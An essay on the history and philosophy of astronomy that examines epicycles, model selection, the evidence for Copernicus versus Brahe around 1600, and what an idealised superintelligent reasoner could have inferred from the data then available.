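Two evenly turning circles still leave large errors. For Mars, the simplified formula is sometimes off by more than ten degrees, even as seen from the Sun. Ptolemy addressed this with the equant. Another remedy is to keep adding circles, which can make the errors as small as desired.

The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson used Fourier series to prove this in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960). In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Fourier had shown how to build repeating motions from simple oscillations. Each epicycle adds a turning arrow with its own length, speed and starting angle, and a sum of these arrows is a Fourier series. If a planet repeats a closed path of finite length at regular intervals, some series of this kind converges to its motion evenly over the whole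 path. So for any error you choose, however small, a finite number of epicycles will keep the calculated planet within that error of the real one at every moment. If the error is too small for any instrument to detect, no observation of the path can reveal the difference.

Hanson's favourite example is a planet whose epicycles trace a square orbit. The second circle is a ninth the size of the first and turns backwards three times as fast. The third is a twenty-fifth the size of the first and turns forwards five times as fast, and the pattern continues through the odd numbers. Four circles trace the square with an error of at most about 5 per cent of the distance from its centre to a corner, and ten reduce the error to about 2 per cent. Hanson adds that epicycles can also fit an orbit that never exactly repeats, provided that it comes close enough to repeating and that the circles' periods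 can be in any ratio.

With no limit on the number of circles, the idea that heavenly motions are made of circles is compatible with ellipses, squares and triangles, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Ptolemy's actual scheme, with one epicycle and one equant for most planets, was much more restrictive and could fail to fit the data. Hanson, who wanted to defend Ptolemy, complained that historians blamed the failure of the old astronomy on weak mathematics, when its mathematics was in principle as powerful as ours for the problems it faced. He was right, but because the mathematics was so powerful, a good fit with many circles is little evidence about the heavens. Li, Ji and Zhang (2022), in *From Kepler to Newton*, make the similar point that neural networks fitted to planetary data can predict accurately without helping anyone understand why the planets move as they do.

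### The epicycles that nobody added

According to a popular story, medieval astronomers actually did this, adding epicycles to epicycles as observations improved, until the system was about to collapse and Copernicus rescued them. Ash Vardanian, who works on AI infrastructure, retold the story in an October 2025 post that compares language models to epicycles and describes astronomers "layering dozens of cycles" to fit past data. Kuhn gave a more respectable version in 1962, writing that astronomy's complexity had been increasing far faster than its accuracy.

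The historian Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, looked for the extra circles and found none. He recomputed the Alfonsine tables and found that they used Ptolemy's original model, with an off-centre deferent, an equant and a single epicycle for each of the outer planets, and almost all of Ptolemy's numbers. He then used the tables to generate three centuries of daily planetary positions and compared these with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker around 1500. The match was so close that Stoeffler must have used the same simple scheme. He would have had every reason to use a better one with more circles if it had existed.

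Medieval astronomers also had few observations to fit extra circles to. Gingerich points out that recorded observations are almost completely absent before 1450. He judges that even the ablest European astronomers of the 1460s could only just understand Ptolemy again and could hardly have improved on him. An *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article nevertheless claimed that each planet had needed forty to sixty epicycles by the thirteenth century.

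Gingerich's calculations concern the tables that Europeans used for prediction, so they don't rule out new models elsewhere. Boccaletti, who writes of a "crowd of epicycles", notes that astronomers writing in Arabic modified Ptolemy's models several times. But in Europe, Copernicus was the person best known for putting small circles on circles. He considered what *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* quotes as an "epicyclepicyclet", a small circle carried by an epicycle on a deferent.

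The usual comparison, eighty circles for Ptolemy and thirty-four for Copernicus, is therefore worthless. For motion in longitude alone, Gingerich counts 15 circles in Ptolemy's system and 18 in Copernicus's. He still thinks Copernicus simplified astronomy in a profound sense, because the heliocentric system fixes the sizes of the orbits relative to one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes several kinds of simplicity, including fewer entities, fewer adjustable parameters and a more unified explanation. Copernicus's system was simpler in the last sense, although it used more circles.

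For most of the Middle Ages, hardly anyone in Europe was in a position to try improving the epicycles, so we can't learn from the history what a first-rate mind could have achieved by doing so. A superintelligence could have worked very hard at improving them, and would soon have had to decide when to stop.

### When an extra circle is worth having

Adding circles risks overfitting, which means matching the noise in past data so closely that predictions of new data get worse. Brahe's measurements of planetary positions had errors of a few arcminutes. With enough epicycles, an astronomer could fit a model to every measurement exactly, errors included, and those errors would then distort the model's predictions for next year.

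In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how much of a model's success comes from fitting noise. His method starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, which is higher when the fit is better. It then subtracts the number of parameters the astronomer adjusted to fit the data. The result estimates how well the model will do, on average, with new data of the same kind. The method subtracts one per parameter because an unnecessary parameter typically gains half a unit by fitting noise in the old data and loses half a unit on the new data, where the noise is different.

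Suppose an astronomer has twenty positions for a planet, each with a typical error of 4 arcminutes. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model's log-likelihood is a constant minus the sum of its squared misses divided by 32 (twice the square of 4). The constant is the same for every model, so we can ignore it when comparing them.

| | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | Log-likelihood | Akaike score |
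|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4 | 288 | −9 | −13 |
| With an extra epicycle that helps a little | 7 | 224 | −7 | −14 |
| With an extra epicycle that helps a lot | 7 | 128 | −4 | −11 |

The extra epicycle adds three parameters (its radius, speed and starting position). In the second row, it improves the fit by only two units, which is less than the penalty for adding them. In the third row, it improves the fit by five units, which is enough to justify including it.

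Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into the philosophy of science with *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories ...* (1994). Philosophers had generally held that data alone can't determine which kind of curve to fit, so the choice must rest on simplicity or prior belief. Forster and Sober replied that simplicity matters because it helps prediction, using Ptolemy and Copernicus as an example. Copernicus uses one yearly motion for all the planets, while Ptolemy gives each planet its own. If both fit about equally well, the system with fewer adjustable numbers should predict better.

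To predict directions with the simplified circles above, Ptolemy's model needs two periods, two starting positions and one ratio of radii for each planet. That makes 25 numbers for five planets, plus two for the Sun's yearly motion, for a total of 27. The Copernican model needs a distance, a period and a starting position for each planet, plus a period and a starting position for the Earth, for a total of 17. If the two fit equally well, the Copernican model is ahead by ten units, which is a very large lead.

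But the count of 27 includes the yearly motions in Ptolemy's system as free numbers, although his rules tied every one of them to the Sun. If we count those rules as part of his framework, the ten extra numbers disappear and he has 17 as well. I think most readers will feel that the rules are arbitrary, but the Akaike score doesn't measure arbitrariness. Brahe's system is an even clearer case, because it has the same 17 numbers as Copernicus's and gives the same directions, so the two scores are exactly equal.

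The premise of equal fit is also only roughly true, as Brahe's comparisons in Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* show.

Myrvold and Harper (2002) raise more general objections in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*. The Akaike score can only rank the kinds of model that someone has thought to compare, so it would never have led an astronomer with a list of circle-based models to the ellipse. The score is also a noisy estimate. In the example above, the simple model beats the model with one extra epicycle by one unit, and another twenty nights of observation could easily reverse that.

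Their main objection is that the score concerns new data of the same kind as the old. They fit a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable numbers, to the periods and distances of the six planets known to Kepler. It matches those planets more closely than Kepler's 1619 law linking period and distance, and it would better predict further measurements of them. But for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, the polynomial gives roughly twice the true period of 84 years, while Kepler's law gives the correct figure.

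Myrvold and Harper conclude that a good theory should not only fit the data but also let us measure the same physical quantity from different phenomena and get the same answer. In Newton's theory, each planet's orbit gives a value for the Sun's pull at any chosen distance. At seven Earth–Sun distances, the six planets give values between 0.8055 and 0.8120, which agree to within one per cent. The polynomial's coefficients have no such physical meaning, so we have no reason to trust the polynomial at distances where there are no planets. This is a strong argument for Newton's physics, but nobody in 1600 could have used it.

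### Eight arcminutes

Kepler pushed a circle-based model of Mars as far as he could. He put the Sun where Ptolemy had put the Earth and kept the equant, but he let the Sun and the equant lie at different distances from the centre of Mars's circle. He therefore needed four observations instead of three to fix the model. He chose four occasions between 1587 and 1595 when Mars stood opposite the Sun, because the Earth is then directly between the two and Mars appears in the same direction as it would from the Sun. The calculation had no direct solution, so he had to guess, check and correct. He told his readers he had gone through it at least seventy times.

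The result matched the longitudes of Mars to within 2 arcminutes and 12 arcseconds, about as well as Brahe could observe. The centre of the circle lay 0.61 of the way from the Sun to the equant. This is almost exactly the 5 to 3 ratio that would have improved Ptolemy's model, which puts the centre 0.625 of the way along.

Then Kepler checked the distances. When Mars is not opposite the Sun, the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle, and he could work out its angles and so the relative lengths of its sides. Boccaletti explains that these distances put the centre of the circle nearly halfway between the Sun and the equant, where Ptolemy would have put it. But with the centre halfway, the longitudes were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. No position of the centre gave Kepler both the right longitudes and the right distances.

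Modern algebra shows where the 8 arcminutes come from. Call the distance from the circle's centre to the Sun e, as a fraction of the radius. If the equant is equally far from the centre on the other side, the model's greatest error in direction, as seen from the Sun, is about e²/4 radians. For Mars, e is 0.093, which gives 7.5 arcminutes. For Jupiter and Saturn the formula gives only 2 and 2.5, less than the usual error in Brahe's observations. If Kepler had worked on either of those planets instead, he would probably have found nothing wrong with Ptolemy's arrangement.

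He could also have ignored the error, but he trusted Brahe's observations, and he wrote that these eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy". He then replaced the equant with an early form of his area law, kept the circle, and again found discrepancies of about 8 arcminutes. He tried an oval only after that, and then the ellipse. The change of shape was tiny, since Mars's ellipse is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long.

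Only one kind of circle-based model had reached its limit. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that fairly simple extensions of the old models could have matched Brahe's observations in both longitude and latitude. Kepler had already made some of these changes, such as measuring from the true Sun, and others required only one or two extra epicycles, which sixteenth-century mathematicians could have worked out. Fourier's method likewise yields an off-centre circle with three small epicycles that reproduces Kepler's motion for Mars to within about one arcminute, as seen from the Sun.

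A superintelligence in 1600 could have found those epicycles easily, so Brahe's data alone would not have forced it to give up circles. It would still have had a reason to prefer the ellipse, which needs fewer adjustable numbers. Even if the three epicycles turn at exact multiples of the planet's own rate, each needs a radius and a starting position, which adds six numbers that Kepler's model doesn't need. If both models fit equally well, the ellipse scores better on Akaike's criterion by six units of log-likelihood.

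None of this helps decide whether the Earth moves, because an astronomer can redraw Kepler's ellipses around a resting Earth, as he can the circles. The two versions have the same parameters and predict the same directions, so they get the same Akaike score. Kepler used this equivalence to get the Earth's position for his triangles. He converted Brahe's theory of how the Sun goes round the Earth into a theory of how the Earth goes round the Sun.

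## Whether the best reasoning of 1600 favoured a moving Earth

Kepler and Galileo had both sided with Copernicus by 1600, before they did their own great work. They were right about the Earth, but people can be right by luck. If the evidence available in 1600 gave good reasons to believe that the Earth moves, a better reasoner than Kepler should have found them. If it didn't, such a reasoner might well have sided with Brahe.

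### Luck or good reasons

Many historians and philosophers of science think the early Copernicans were lucky. *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023) traces this view to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote in 1908 that logic had been on the side of Cardinal Bellarmine and Pope Urban VIII, not of Kepler and Galileo. Kuhn thought that the harmony of Copernicus's system could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers". Graney has written that science still favoured a stationary Earth in the mid-seventeenth century, and Salmon's verdict in favour of Brahe is part of the same tradition.

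They argue that an astronomer in 1600 could, with suitable auxiliary assumptions, derive every major phenomenon in the sky from either a moving or a resting Earth, so the observations could not favour either side. In their view, simplicity could not settle the question either, because Copernicus had kept small epicycles, so astronomers had little except taste to guide their choice.

In 1975, Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar accepted that a clever astronomer can make either the Ptolemaic or the Copernican framework fit the facts, but denied that the facts then support both equally. They argued that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory yields it without being adjusted to do so. Zahar had earlier made this depend on how the scientist arrived at the theory, counting even a known fact as novel if it played no part in that reasoning.

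Neil Thomason argued in 1992 that retrograde motion cannot count as novel support for Copernicus by Zahar's test, because it was the dominant problem of Western astronomy and Copernicus certainly wanted to explain it. Thomason also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Brahe.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Crupi revives the 1975 argument with a test that leaves biography out. An observed fact F strongly confirms the core of a theory, T, if three conditions hold:

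- (a) F follows from T together with some other observed facts, E.
- (b) F does not follow from T alone.
- (c) E and F are logically independent of each other.

Evidence that passes this test is use-novel. Astronomers may have known F for two thousand years, but it follows from the core of the theory and other facts, and nobody had to fit the theory to it. Statisticians do something similar when they fit a model to part of their data and then check how well it predicts the rest.

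Mars is always opposite the Sun in the middle of its retrograde motion. Copernicus's core claims, that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun and that the outer ones take longer, imply this rule when combined with two observations, that Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun and that it sometimes moves backwards. A planet inside the Earth's orbit can never appear at a right angle to the Sun, so Mars must be outside. An outer planet can seem to move backwards only while the Earth is overtaking it, and the Earth is then between it and the Sun, so Mars must be opposite the Sun when it moves backwards. The core claims alone don't imply the rule, because they don't settle whether Mars is inside or outside the Earth's orbit.

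The core of Ptolemy's theory is only that the Earth rests and each planet goes round it on a few circles, so the backward loops could come at any time. His full system puts them opposite the Sun only because it includes a rule that they occur there. With that rule, F follows from the theory alone and fails condition (b).

Venus is another example. It passes the Sun in the sky every 292 days on average. In a heliocentric system, an outer planet takes more than a year between passages, because the Earth has to gain a whole lap on it. Venus must therefore be an inner planet, so it should never appear opposite the Sun, and it never does. The core of Ptolemy's theory would allow Venus to appear at any angle from the Sun.

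Crupi lists nine such facts, but some of them overlap. He derives the order of the intervals between retrograde motions (780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter, 378 for Saturn) from the intervals between the planets' passages behind the Sun, and then derives the passages from the retrograde motions. This counts one connection twice, and he does the same with another connection for Mercury and Venus.

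He is also not quite right that the Copernican core guarantees that every planet sometimes moves backwards. A planet outside the Earth's orbit seems to reverse only if the Earth covers more distance per day than it does. A planet that took 1.2 years to go round at 1.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would travel 1.25 times as fast as the Earth and never seem to reverse. The core allows such a planet, which is why E above has to include the observation that Mars does reverse.

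These repairs leave most of the list intact. Even Thomason accepted two items by Zahar's stricter standard: Mars makes larger backward loops than Jupiter, and Jupiter larger ones than Saturn; and Venus makes larger ones than Mercury. Nobody would have expected the size of the loops to have much to do with the layout of the heavens, yet the core of Copernicus's theory gets both comparisons right.

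Astronomers of the time nearly had this argument themselves. The Jesuit Christopher Clavius wrote in 1581 that it was no surprise if someone as ingenious as Copernicus had found another way to account for the appearances, because false premises can lead to true conclusions. Kepler rejected this kind of reasoning in his book of 1596, writing that someone who puts the Sun at the centre can infer one phenomenon from another, forwards and backwards, without difficulty. Clavius was right that a clever person can make a theory fit any list of facts, but cleverness does not explain why so few assumptions link so many of the facts.

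### Where Brahe belongs

The weakest part of Crupi's case is his treatment of Brahe. He regards the Tychonic system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's, since in both the Earth rests and the planets go round it on combinations of circles. Each planet follows the same path around the Earth, he argues, and the only difference is that Brahe put the Sun at the centre of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles. Nobody could detect that difference before Galileo saw the phases of Venus.

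The paths have the same shape, but those for Mars differ in size, since only Brahe's ever brings Mars closer to us than the Sun is. The larger problem is that Crupi's result depends on how he words the core. Suppose Brahe's core is that the Earth rests, the Sun circles the Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun, with the slower ones farther out.

Crupi's test can be run again with the Sun circling the Earth and Mars circling the Sun. Seen from the Earth, Mars is sometimes at a right angle to the Sun, so its circle around the Sun must be larger than the Sun's circle around the Earth, and must enclose the Earth. The Sun carries Mars's whole circle with it. When Mars is on the opposite side of the Earth from the Sun, the motion that takes the Sun east takes Mars west. Mars can move backwards only around that time. This derivation uses the same E as before and reaches the same F.

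The same goes for the rest of the list, because all nine facts concern the directions in which we see the planets, and Brahe's arrangement has the same relative motions as Copernicus's. Crupi designed his test so that it wouldn't matter how anyone arrived at a theory, so it wouldn't help him to object that Brahe took these motions from Copernicus. Crupi also cites a letter of 1614 in which Galileo complains that Brahe's system keeps the great difficulties of Ptolemy's, but Galileo doesn't say there which difficulties he means, and they may have been physical.

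Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, instead counts both Copernicus's and Brahe's systems as heliocentric for the purpose of explaining the planets' motions, because the planets circle the Sun in both. That seems the better classification. Crupi has shown that the early Copernicans had excellent evidence, well before the telescope, that the planets go round the Sun, but not that they had such evidence that the Earth does.

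### The argument in numbers

Myrvold reaches a similar result using probabilities. In Bayesian reasoning, a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. The reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of the observations if that hypothesis were true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and its retrograde motions come 2.14 years apart. If the planets circle the Sun, we can calculate the second number from the first. In one year Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, of its circuit, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a lap on it, and gains a full lap in 1/0.468 = 2.14 years. Ptolemy's framework alone doesn't let us calculate one number from the other.

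Myrvold measures the information one fact gives about another in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which learning the first fact raises the probability of the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the interval could fall in any of 64 equally likely ranges. If the planets circle the Sun, Mars's period then gives six bits of information about the interval, whereas on Ptolemy's bare framework it gives none. Myrvold proves that the support two facts together give a hypothesis equals the support each gives alone plus a further term, which measures how much the hypothesis increases the information they give about each other. A theory that connects the facts gets this extra support from the ordinary rules of probability, without any assumption that nature is simple.

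Ptolemy's actual system, with its rules about the Sun, also connects the two numbers, and Myrvold agrees that the evidence raises its probability just as much. But its prior probability is lower, because it is only one special case of the Ptolemaic framework, and nothing in the framework made that case likely.

Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, describe how to score a framework by how well its models predict the data. The score is an average over the models, weighted by the probability the framework gives each one. Naturalists made this kind of comparison when they stopped arranging living things in a single chain and adopted a branching tree. A framework that allows nearly anything gives each model little probability, so it can score lower than a more restrictive framework even if one of its models fits the data perfectly.

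Here is a worked example for the planets, with made-up numbers. The evidence is that the motions of all five planets are linked to the Sun's. Brahe's and Copernicus's frameworks both guarantee this, because the planets orbit the Sun in each. On Ptolemy's framework, suppose the chance of the link is 1 in 10 for the first planet. It rises to 1 in 2 for each of the other four, because anyone who had seen the link in one planet would half expect it in the next. The chance for all five is then 1 in 160. One reasoner trusts Aristotle's physics and starts out thinking a moving Earth very unlikely, while another has realised that a falling ball would share the Earth's motion and starts with no preference between Brahe and Copernicus.

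| Framework | Trusts Aristotle: before | Trusts Aristotle: after | Accepts shared motion: before | Accepts shared motion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 90% | 5.3% | 90% | 5.3% |
| Brahe | 9% | 85.2% | 5% | 47.3% |
| Copernicus | 1% | 9.5% | 5% | 47.3% |

Both reasoners begin by thinking it 90 per cent likely that the planets circle the Earth, and both end up about 95 per cent sure that they circle the Sun. But the odds between Brahe and Copernicus stay at 9 to 1 for one reasoner and even for the other, because those odds depend on physics and no record of the planets' directions can change them. Myrvold remarks that anyone who believed, as Ptolemy did, that a turning Earth would always leave the clouds behind ought to have regarded Copernicus's theory as untenable.

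Some Copernicans appealed directly to simplicity. Copernicus's pupil Rheticus compared God to a clockmaker who leaves out every unnecessary wheel. Myrvold objects that Rheticus supported this only by citing an ancient authority, and that nature as we observe it is sparing in some ways and extravagant in others.

In a modern version, simplicity determines the prior. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This would penalise a Ptolemaic program that stored each planet's yearly motion separately. It would not distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's on the planets' directions alone, because a program that prints directions doesn't have to specify which body is at rest.

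Philosophers still argue about whether a good explanation deserves credit beyond this. Myrvold's later paper *On the Evidential Import of Unification* holds that tracing phenomena to a common origin has at best a limited role as a rule of thumb. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid reply in *Unification and Surprise* that he takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence, and that observations outside a theory's intended domain matter too. Their reply seems right in this case, because the planets' directions could not distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's, so other evidence was needed.

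### Why Aristarchus persuaded so few

Greek astronomers of the third century BC already knew facts like Crupi's nine. If those facts were good reasons to believe Copernicus, they should also have been good reasons to believe Aristarchus, who proposed eighteen centuries earlier that the Earth moves round the Sun. Yet on the usual account, almost nobody believed him. Crupi considers this a serious and neglected problem for his own side.

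His preferred answer comes from the physicist and historian Lucio Russo. Russo thinks that later Greek astronomers, above all Hipparchus, accepted and developed the theory, and that it was lost during a long break in scientific work before Ptolemy. Hardly any astronomical writing survives from that period, so Russo relies on hints in Roman authors. Seneca, for example, reports the view that planets only seem to go backwards, much as ships under full sail can seem to stand still. This is suggestive, but Crupi admits that Russo's position is far outside the mainstream. It also doesn't explain why Ptolemy didn't revive the idea.

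The historian Christián Carman argues instead that Copernicus's theory was new. Archimedes' short summary, the main surviving report of Aristarchus's theory, gives this view some support, because it has the Earth circling the Sun but doesn't mention the other planets. If Aristarchus's theory didn't give those planets Sun-centred orbits, it could not have explained their retrograde motion, and none of Crupi's facts would have supported it.

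The worked example suggests a third answer. A Greek astronomer who trusted the physics of the day could have noticed every one of these coincidences and still have thought a moving Earth unlikely. That reasoning should have led him to something like Brahe's system, but as far as anyone knows, no Greek proposed one. Some ancient writers had Mercury and Venus circling the Sun, but not the other planets. Extending the idea to all five planets needed no new observation, yet it took until the 1580s. Human astronomers evidently missed a good many inferences that a superintelligence could have made.

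### What thought alone could have added

Reasoning could have answered the objection about falling bodies. A passenger playing catch below deck on a smoothly sailing ship doesn't have to allow for the ship's speed, and a ball dropped from the masthead lands at the foot of the mast. Giordano Bruno used the ship example in a book of 1584, so the argument was available by 1600. A reasoner who took it seriously would have moved from the left half of the table to the right.

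Reasoning alone could not have resolved the problems of the giant stars and the missing parallax. A reasoner could suspect that the stars' apparent widths were an illusion, but would have needed new observations to confirm it and far better instruments to detect the parallax.

The evidence available in 1600 also contained a pattern that does distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's. Kepler published it in 1619 as a law tying a planet's period to its distance from the Sun, and the distances in Copernicus's book fit it to within about 4 per cent. When fitted to the other five planets, the law implies that a planet at the Earth's distance should take one year to orbit. In Copernicus's system the Earth is such a planet, and it does take one year. In Brahe's system the year is the period of the Sun's circle around the Earth, which has a different centre from the planets' orbits, so there is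 no reason for that period to fit their law.

To continue with made-up numbers, say this match is twenty times more likely if Copernicus is right. Say also that the giant stars count ten to one against him, because if Brahe is wrong they are probably some kind of illusion that no one had reason to expect. The reasoner who began with even odds would then favour a moving Earth by 2 to 1, while the one who trusted Aristotle would still favour a resting Earth by 9 to 2.

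Better use of old data can therefore change which theory the evidence favours. *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter* makes a similar claim about papers from 1974 that persuaded many astronomers that galaxies contain unseen mass. Those papers described existing data with a shared model of a galaxy's outer halo, so measurements that had seemed unrelated now constrained one another.

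A superintelligence could have gone further than Kepler. A body that moves in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre in proportion to r/T². By Kepler's law T² is proportional to r³, so the planets' acceleration towards the Sun falls off as 1/r². The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, a figure known since antiquity. If the Earth's pull weakens in the same way, it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker at the Moon than on the ground. A falling ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, and dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0027, which matches the Moon's acceleration in its monthly circle. The only missing data was a good value for the rate at which things fall, which someone could have measured by rolling a ball down a sloping board and timing it with a water clock.

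Venus's orbit shows how strongly the Sun pulls, and the Moon's orbit shows how strongly the Earth does. In 1600 astronomers thought the Sun was only about 19 times as far away as the Moon, but even that figure makes the Sun's pull about 40 times as strong as the Earth's at the same distance. (The true figure is about 390, which makes it about 333,000 times as strong.) If the pull between two bodies is mutual, and a body that pulls harder is also harder to move, then the Earth must do nearly all the moving, which contradicts Brahe's claim that it is stationary.

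These steps look easy because Newton took them. A reasoner in 1600 would have had to pick them out from a vast number of ideas that lead nowhere, including some that Kepler pursued for years. But Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, proposes a route to the law of gravitation that he thinks was feasible with Galileo's knowledge and skill. If an exceptional human could have discovered it in 1611, a superintelligence probably could have done so in 1600.

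### How far fixed data can take a reasoner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes a much bolder claim about what intelligence can do with little data. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a civilisation full of Einsteins that receives a few million bits from another universe and works out much of that universe's physics. Its scientists guard against overfitting by showing bright students 32 rows of the message and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

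The computational physicist who blogs as titotal thinks this is wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames rule out a great many possible worlds, but later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video of falling apples seems to count against Newton's theory, because the apples fall towards the ground and not towards each other. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball, in a case that kept out draughts.

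Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky says the system would have relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal reads him as saying it would give relativity a high probability. In the terms used for Copernicus, Yudkowsky's claim is mostly about conceiving a theory, and titotal's objection is about accepting it. In 1600, anyone with access to a library could get the idea of a moving Earth from books.

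*That Alien Message* also states that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. The planets' directions are the same whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest, so even a million of Brahe's measurements carry no information on that question. The reasoner who got from planetary periods to gravity combined them with evidence from falling balls and the Moon, and the evidence available in 1600 was much richer than three frames of an apple.

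Chaos is another limit. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that small uncertainties grow exponentially in some systems, so no reasoner can predict them for long. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. This hardly matters for the astronomers' problem, because the planets stay predictable for vastly longer than anyone had been observing them. More relevantly, one reader commented on the piece that good pinball players don't calculate the ball's whole path but keep it where they can control it. Intelligent agents can act as well as predict, so an astronomer who lacks the evidence can go and get it.

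### Choosing a decisive observation

An observation helps to decide between two theories to the extent that its possible results have different probabilities under each. By that standard, most astronomical work in 1600 was useless for choosing between Brahe and Copernicus, even if it improved the astronomical tables. A superintelligence that could request observations would look for ones where the two theories' predictions differ by enough to detect.

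| Observation | Earth at rest | Earth moves as Copernicus held | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More planetary positions | no difference | no difference | nothing new |
| Ball dropped 100 metres at 45° north | lands straight below | lands 1.6 cm to the east | a tall tower and many drops |
| Stars followed for a year (aberration) | no shift | 20 arcseconds to either side | very stable instruments |
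| Long pendulum in Prague | swings in a fixed direction | direction turns 11.5° an hour | a heavy weight and a long wire |

The falling-ball experiment would have required more patience than ingenuity. If single drops scatter by 10 centimetres, the average of 600 drops is uncertain by about 0.4 centimetres, small enough to reveal a drift of 1.6 centimetres. The experimenter would also have had to keep out draughts and release each ball without a push.

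Aberration is the only item in the table that bears on the Earth's orbit around the Sun, and it would have been easier to detect than parallax. Brahe's measurements were accurate to about one arcminute, so the average of a hundred would be accurate to 6 arcseconds if their errors were purely random. They weren't, because an instrument that sags or swells with the seasons produces the same error every night. Still, aberration shifts a star's apparent position by a total of 40 arcseconds over the year, and a system that knew to look for this shift could have designed instruments to avoid the problem.

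A superintelligence could also have had a telescope built. Craftsmen had been making spectacle lenses for about three centuries, and a weak convex lens and a strong concave one in a tube make a telescope that magnifies by the ratio of their focal lengths. At a magnification of twenty, it shows the phases of Venus. Seeing them would have ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement ten years before Galileo did, but they are consistent with Brahe's.

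A pendulum would have given the most evidence for the least effort. At the North Pole, a heavy weight on a long wire keeps swinging in the same direction relative to the stars while the Earth turns beneath it, so the swing appears to turn 15 degrees an hour. Elsewhere the rate is 15 degrees times the sine of the latitude, which gives 11.5 degrees in Prague, where Brahe spent his last years. An evening's watching would have shown that the Earth spins, though not that it goes round the Sun, and Brahe's former assistant Longomontanus did later combine Brahe's arrangement with a spinning Earth. But it would have refuted the physics that made a moving Earth seem absurd. Every part of the apparatus was available in 1600, but nobody had a reason to watch the direction of the swing. Léon Foucault first demonstrated the effect in 1851, more than a century and a half after Newton published the laws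 that explain it.

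## When greater intelligence produces a better defence of the accepted view

Even Foucault's pendulum would not have forced anyone to give up a resting Earth. A determined defender could have replied that the heavens, turning once a day, drag the pendulum's swing round with them. Finding replies like this takes cleverness, so a superintelligence might have been the best defender the old astronomy ever had. The argument goes like this:

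1. Anyone can keep a framework, whatever they observe, by changing auxiliary assumptions.
2. Changes that also fit everything else people know are hard to find, and finding them takes ingenuity.
3. So a more ingenious reasoner can hold on to a false framework for longer.

The first premise comes from Duhem, who argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own. To predict where Mars will be tonight, an astronomer needs a framework, a set of numbers, and assumptions about the instrument and how air bends light. If Mars turns up somewhere else, the astronomer can deduce only that at least one of these is wrong. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

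Logic guarantees only that some change will save the framework, and that change may be silly, such as assuming that the observer was drunk.

A fair reasoner also has to consider how probable each repair is. Suppose a rival predicted three independent observations, and the accepted framework needs a separate repair to explain each one. If each repair has one chance in ten of being true, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 1,000. If a cleverer defender finds three repairs that each have an even chance, the factor is only 8, and people have a better reason to keep the framework. But a defender who only writes a more persuasive case for the one-in-ten repairs hasn't changed the odds.

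The conclusion also covers only what an ingenious reasoner *can* do. The same ingenuity would help it find flaws in its repairs and think of rival frameworks, so what it actually does will depend on its goals.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Some repairs are good science, and Lakatos proposed a test for telling them from excuses. He used the term "research programme" for a framework's core and the changing auxiliary assumptions that protect it. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its changes only account for facts that others have already found. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed one change of each kind to defend Newton's theory of gravity.

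By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position predicted using Newton's theory. Le Verrier kept the theory and changed an auxiliary assumption, the list of planets. He supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. John Couch Adams did a similar calculation independently in England. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle began searching that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin, and the same night he found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

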